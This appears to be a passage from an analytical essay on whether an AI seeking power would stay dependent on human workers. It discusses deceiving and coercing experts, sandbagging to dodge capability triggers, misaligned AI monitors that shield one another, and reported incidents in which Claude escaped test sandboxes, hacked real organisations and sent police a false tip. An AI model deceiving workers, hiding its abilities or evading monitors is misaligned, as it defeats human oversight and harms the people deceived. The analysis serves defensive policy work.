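An AI could also save money by making dismissal more painful. *In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) uses a model of this kind to argue that the threat of prison let Stalin's government pay lower wages to workers outside the camps. VoxEU's *Stalin's no-shirking condition* compares this with the Depression in the West, when mass unemployment helped to keep wages down. An AI that controlled most employers could threaten workers with either prison or unemployment. It would lose a worker each time it carried out a threat, but that would matter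 little if the worker were easy to replace.

The way an employer organizes work can also make supervision easier. In *Fordism and Unfree Labour*, Hachtmann describes the assembly line as a "technology of domination" that German companies used on concentration camp prisoners. On an assembly line, the machinery sets the pace, and a supervisor can easily see who has fallen behind.

Workers also need less guarding if they have nowhere to escape to. In early 1942 the Germans put the first civilian workers from the occupied Soviet Union in guarded camps behind barbed wire. According to Spoerer, the authorities realized after a few months that they didn't need to guard them directly, because the workers' homes were under German occupation or on the far side of the front. If an AI controlled every country, its workers would be in a similar position.

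### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Cameras are much less useful for supervising experts, because an engineer who is thinking hard about a problem may look the same as one who is daydreaming. Much of what experts know is also tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. The blog post *The Silicon Leash* gives the example of a machine in a chip plant that runs slightly too hot. The morning shift knows to adjust the settings, but the manual doesn't mention the problem. An experienced engineer may also look at a pattern of defects and know at once what went wrong, without being able to explain how they know.

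*The Silicon Leash* argues that an AI that seized power by force would lose all this knowledge, because the AI couldn't extract it from people who won't cooperate. Even total surveillance wouldn't reveal why an expert feels that something is wrong. It concludes that any superintelligent AI will depend on human cooperation for at least a decade.

Lee makes a similar point by imagining that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AI systems to do those workers' jobs, since that would be very profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what was missing from the textbooks and through trial and error.

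Both replies concern AI systems more capable than today's. Another reply, which works even if the AI never learns what the experts know, is that experts will work willingly if the AI has deceived them or pays them well. The engineers who adjust the overheating machine already use their knowledge every day for an employer who can't read their minds, and they would have no reason to stop if an AI secretly took control of the company. The argument in *The Silicon Leash* is about an AI that takes control by force, so it has little bearing on one that nobody has noticed.

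How much an AI would save by deceiving an expert depends on how much she would dislike helping it. Suppose an engineer has a 60 percent chance of fixing a fault if she tries, and a 20 percent chance, by luck, if she only pretends to try. She would need $100 to make up for the effort of trying. The AI can see only whether she fixes the fault, so it offers a bonus for success. Trying raises her chance by 40 percentage points, so a $250 bonus is just enough to make trying worthwhile.

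If she learned that she was working for a hostile AI, and would pay $1,000 to keep each fault from being fixed, the bonus would have to rise to $1,250. An AI with a few thousand experts could easily afford that. But if each fixed fault brought the AI closer to killing her family, she might refuse at any price. The AI would then have to deceive her, threaten her or do without her.

The AI might also notice if an engineer was only pretending to try. Out of 40 faults, she would fix about 8, while the AI would expect her to fix about 24. She would be safer if all her colleagues failed just as often, because the AI might conclude that the faults had become harder. Quiet resistance among experts therefore works best if they coordinate, which is difficult when the AI may be listening.

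Experts can also lose their leverage by sharing what they know. If engineers teach an AI as willingly as they would teach a new colleague, the AI may eventually need them no more than it needs anyone else. They would probably do so if the company paid them to and they didn't know the AI's goals. So they might be best able to stop the AI before they have taught it, when they have the least reason to think they should.

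### Instructions through an earpiece

An AI could also make experts less necessary by watching ordinary workers through cameras and telling them what to do. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that this will happen before robots take over physical work, because it requires only better AI.

The post estimates that physical output might increase about tenfold. AI instructions could make each worker about twice as productive, better planning could make firms about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as people lost office jobs to AI. Multiplying these gives 12, which the post rounds down to 10 because the figures are so uncertain.

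Only the first two would reduce the number of workers an AI needs for a given amount of work. Together they make each worker six times as productive, so an AI that would otherwise need ten million people could manage with about 1.7 million. The estimate may be too optimistic, because it partly assumes that AI could bring ordinary firms up to the level of the best ones. Some of the best firms may owe their success to things that advice can't provide, such as newer machines.

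Needing less skill from workers may reduce their leverage more than needing fewer of them. Suppose again that only 100,000 people can do a certain job, so the AI can expect ten volunteers. If instructions through an earpiece let ten million people do it, the AI can expect a thousand. Experts who refused to work would then be much easier to replace. The AI could also use the cameras to see who was working slowly.

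However, an AI can't tell workers what it doesn't know. If only the morning shift knows about the overheating machine, a newcomer taking the AI's instructions through an earpiece will still ruin chips. For the hardest jobs, the AI would first have to learn from the experts or by trial and error. It would have time to do that while the experts still worked for it, but not during a strike.

### If nobody came to work

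All these numbers depend on the assumption that an AI would fail without its workers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a sufficiently capable AI might survive even if everyone died. He imagines an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It could scavenge more chips and panels from empty houses and data centers, and use its robots to build more robots. Solar panels can last 30 years. Byrnes accepts that the AI would need a long time to learn to make new chips, but he thinks it would have that time.

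Critics reply that AI systems depend on a power grid that would fail within days, and that machines would start to break down within weeks or months without spare parts. One critic concedes that an AI with its own solar power could slowly rebuild industry, but thinks the first AIs able to do this would need far more computing power than Byrnes expects.

If the critics are right, a large enough strike could stop an AI. Byrnes's argument implies that a strike might cut off nearly all the AI's computing power and still leave some copies running. People would then have to search for the remaining copies, but these would be much weaker, and the searchers would have a good chance of finding and destroying them.

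## Whether lost leverage can be recovered

Someone who accepts the argument from dependence can grant that workers who don't know they serve an AI have no leverage for now, and still think people are fairly safe, because the workers could regain that leverage as long as the AI needs them. A newspaper story exposing the AI could lead a million workers to strike within days, and the AI would then be as vulnerable as if it had never hidden.

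This is probably the strongest objection to the reply. Someone who raises it accepts that pay, deception and institutions can keep people at work, and denies only that the point of no return has passed.

### Hidden, blocked and ended leverage

How strong the objection is depends on whether people's leverage is hidden, blocked or gone. It is hidden when they could stop the AI but don't know they have a reason to, like the developers in Shulman's quiet takeover. It is blocked when they know and want to stop the AI but can't act together, like Basu's baker, weaver and fuel seller. It is gone when the AI no longer needs them, as happens by late 2029 in *AI 2027*. Refusing to work is then useless, although people might still be able to damage the AI in other ways.

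Some workers know about the AI and could stop it by acting together, but would rather have the wages. They only need to change their minds, which might happen within a day if the AI killed somebody they knew, or might never happen.

If workers have lost leverage because an AI's control is hidden, they can recover it only after somebody discovers that control, proves it, and makes it common knowledge. Discovery is usually the slowest step. The CIA's secret ownership of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, stayed hidden for decades. The Kapp putsch of 1920 was an open coup, and most German unions backed the strike against it on the day the government called for one.

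Workers who discover that they have leverage may also still be unable to use it. A technician who learns that an AI runs her company still has to persuade her colleagues to stop working, and the AI has had time to prepare.

Workers regain blocked leverage when they grow more confident that others will join them, or when they have less to lose by refusing. A strike fund or a public meeting might be enough. Strikers defeated the 1920 Kapp Putsch in Germany within days, while those opposing Myanmar's 2021 coup had not succeeded after five years. Obedience can collapse suddenly, so nobody can predict how long a recovery will take.

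### Where the point of no return lies

People have passed the point of no return if they can no longer stop the takeover, but "can" has two meanings here. A prisoner whose cell door is unlocked can walk out in the sense that nothing blocks him. In another sense he can't if he never learns that the door is unlocked, because he will then stay for his whole sentence.

If "can" means only that a halt would work if people tried it, then people don't pass the point of no return until the AI stops needing them or can defeat any halt. In that sense the objection is correct, but it doesn't help much in predicting what will happen. A more useful question is how likely people are to recover their leverage in time.

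Suppose an AI will stop needing people at the end of 2032. After a warning, people would need a month to check it, two months to organize and a month to shut down every data center, so a warning after August 2032 would be too late. If no warning ever comes, people may have passed the point of no return years earlier, perhaps when the AI took over the software that would have exposed it.

People are also more likely to recover their leverage the longer the AI depends on them. Suppose they have a 5 percent chance each year of recovering it and using it successfully. Over five years, the time in which Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient, the total chance is 23 percent. Over fifty years, Lee's median guess, it is 92 percent. If the AI got better at keeping control, so that the yearly chance halved every ten years, the total chance over fifty years would be 63 percent, and more time would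 add little.

If Lee is right about robots, the objection is much stronger, because an AI that needed people for decades would have to hide their leverage from them or stop them from using it that whole time, while people would only have to use it successfully once.

Mohseni describes how discovery could become less likely without anybody noticing. In his model, monitors look for misaligned AIs and take resources away from those they catch. If the monitors are AIs of the same kind, some of them will be misaligned too, and won't report the others.

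Suppose aligned AIs give a quarter of their resources to people and misaligned ones give nothing. If all the monitors are aligned, they catch half of the misaligned AIs and take everything they have. On average, a misaligned AI then loses half its resources while an aligned one gives up only a quarter, so misaligned AIs die out. But if more than half of the AIs, and so of the monitors, are misaligned, the monitors catch fewer than a quarter of the misaligned AIs. Misaligned AIs then do better than aligned ones and spread, which leaves even fewer aligned monitors. People could still bring in monitors from outside, if they knew they needed to.

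### How each form of control fails

A single document may be enough to expose a deception overnight, but only if people believe it. Crypto AG survived by denying the charges, and an AI that controlled a company's records could produce a lot of evidence to support a denial.

An AI that relies on wages loses its leverage over workers when the money runs out or they doubt they will be paid. If banks froze its accounts, workers would notice on the next payday, and most would probably leave within a few weeks. Rumors might make them leave sooner, as in a bank run. They wouldn't need to know that their employer was an AI. The AI could lose its workforce through ordinary bad luck, such as a failed investment.

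Control of institutions can survive exposure, as it reportedly did for months when Cortés ruled through the captive Moctezuma. It fails when enough officials doubt that the others will keep obeying. A lost battle or an unpunished act of defiance might create more of that doubt than proof that an AI is in charge would.

A sensible AI would use more than one of these methods. Suppose it relies on deception, pay and institutions, any one of which would keep enough people working, and each has a 20 percent chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same year is only 0.8 percent. But exposing the deception might also lead banks to freeze the AI's accounts and officials to stop trusting the orders they receive. If exposure had a 50 percent chance of causing each of these, independently of the other, the chance of losing all three methods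 would be at least 5 percent.

This gives people a reason to concentrate on exposing an AI, even if exposure wouldn't stop it by itself.

### How quickly people notice

Some of the best public evidence on how quickly people notice unwanted AI behavior comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later.

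Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the organizations hadn't noticed them. Anthropic found all three the day after it started looking.

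In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it about an hour later, after 15 real systems had installed and run it. But Anthropic didn't know that Claude was responsible until the July review. People can therefore notice harm long before they know that an AI caused it.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident after searching 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also commissioned METR to investigate independently, with wide access to its transcripts and staff.

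In October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that normally required a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model used a Philadelphia police form on a page about an unsolved murder to say that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't contain one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account.

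Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but hadn't forbidden it from submitting forms. The company discovered the false tip on September 28, after 72 days. The police say they heard about it on October 7, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

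Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. This saved detectives time, but it also meant they had no reason to ask who had sent the tip.

### Accidents and deliberate efforts

Most of these delays seem to have occurred because nobody looked sooner. Anthropic had the transcripts from the April incidents for about three months, but once it had a reason to search them, it found what it wanted in a day. People could therefore notice such behavior much sooner if they searched continuously. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked every case in the October report in its tests, and it has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring.

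A deliberate effort could be much harder to find. In its September assessment of the hacking incidents, Anthropic reported that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. A hostile AI would probably do both, and it might also be able to alter the transcripts. We also know only about incidents that somebody found, so 72 days isn't a good estimate of how long a typical incident stays secret, and it certainly isn't an upper limit.

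On the other hand, one false tip that harms nobody is easy to overlook, while a takeover would require the AI to do far more, and every step could expose it. If it needed 300 steps, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, it would have about a 5 percent chance of completing them all undetected. Small clues can also lead to bigger ones. For example, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records.

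The accidents show that a company can miss what its own AI is doing for weeks or months, even when the AI makes no attempt to hide it. The public learned of these cases because Anthropic chose to publish them, which it might not have done if a hostile AI had controlled the company. The accidents don't show whether an AI would attempt a takeover, or whether workers would stop working if they found out about one.

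### Tracking dependence

Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labor, chips and power that AI needs still comes from people, as well as how capable AI is. For example, if the share of data center repairs that need a human fell from 95 to 60 percent in a year, people would know they had little time left to use their leverage.

But this measures dependence rather than leverage. The share could stay at 95 percent while an AI gained control of the companies that employed the technicians, and a reassuring number might make people less careful. Tracking the conditions for leverage would help too, such as whether workers can find out who owns their plant and how many of them would have to stop work to halt it. Dependence would also be hard to measure accurately, since the AI companies hold most of the data. A government could test their figures by asking a data center to run for a week without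 its usual technicians.

### Disclosure and identity checks

A law could require employers and clients to tell workers when an AI is hiring them or giving them instructions. This would help people like the applicants on RentAHuman, who had no reliable way to know whether an AI was hiring them.

A hostile AI could lie about being an AI, but the lie would be a crime that the police could investigate before anyone had evidence of a takeover. A greater weakness is that workers would learn from the notice that they were dealing with an AI, but not what its goals were. If most companies used AI managers, workers would also see the notice everywhere and soon stop reading it.

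Banks and hiring websites could also check that a real, accountable person stands behind every payment to a worker. These checks target an AI's ability to pay people, which it could lose quickly if a bank closed its accounts. But North Korea's remote workers already get past such checks with stolen identities and paid helpers, and an AI could do the same. This would cost it money and create more people who might expose it, so the checks would help somewhat against an AI that had just started to recruit. They would help very little against an AI that had taken over an established company, because the company would already have passed them.

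### Whistleblowers

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI systems, has barred employers from punishing some employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously. Employees need reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but not proof. This rule is sensible, because the engineers at Crypto AG who became suspicious could prove very little.

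However, these protections cover only employees of AI developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A technician who noticed something strange at a power station or a chip factory would have to rely on other laws. None of these laws would help much if the AI controlled the officials who received the report, so a whistleblower would also need someone else to tell, such as a newspaper or a foreign government.

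SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a false tip that hurt nobody probably wouldn't count as one. Even if it did, the 15 days would start when the developer discovered the incident, so the law wouldn't have shortened the 72 days in which Anthropic didn't know about it.

### Agreed triggers

Governments, companies and unions could agree in advance on which events would lead them to stop an AI. For example, they might all stop work if independent auditors confirmed that an AI had altered its own monitoring records. Each group would then know when the others were supposed to act, so blocked leverage would be easier to recover.

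Mohseni warns against a trigger that depends only on how capable an AI is, because it rewards AIs for hiding their abilities. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to an AI, and it loses 15 by hiding its abilities, whether or not it is caught. If tests catch the deception half of the time, hiding gains the AI 50 on average, which is more than the 15 it loses, so it hides. Hiding stops being worthwhile only if the tests catch it more than 85 percent of the time. An aligned AI might hide its abilities for the same reason, so catching an AI doing so wouldn't prove that it was hostile.

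A trigger based on bad behavior would have a similar effect on companies. If every incident led to a shutdown, a company would have a strong reason not to search 481 million transcripts for incidents. A better policy would make the response depend on how serious the incident was and have outsiders do some of the searching.

Mohseni also thinks people should bind AI systems to future terms while people can still halt the development of more powerful ones, because people will have less bargaining power later. It is hard to write terms that would still hold against an AI clever enough to find ways around them.

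A trigger for switching off the AI is also useless if pulling it would do more harm than people will accept. If hospitals, water plants and food deliveries all relied on the AI, switching it off could kill many people, and officials might reasonably decide to wait for better evidence. Governments could make the threat of a shutdown more credible by keeping these services able to run without AI for a few months, and by rehearsing the switch. Backup systems and trained staff would be expensive, and a company that paid for them could lose business to one that didn't, so governments would probably have to require or fund them.
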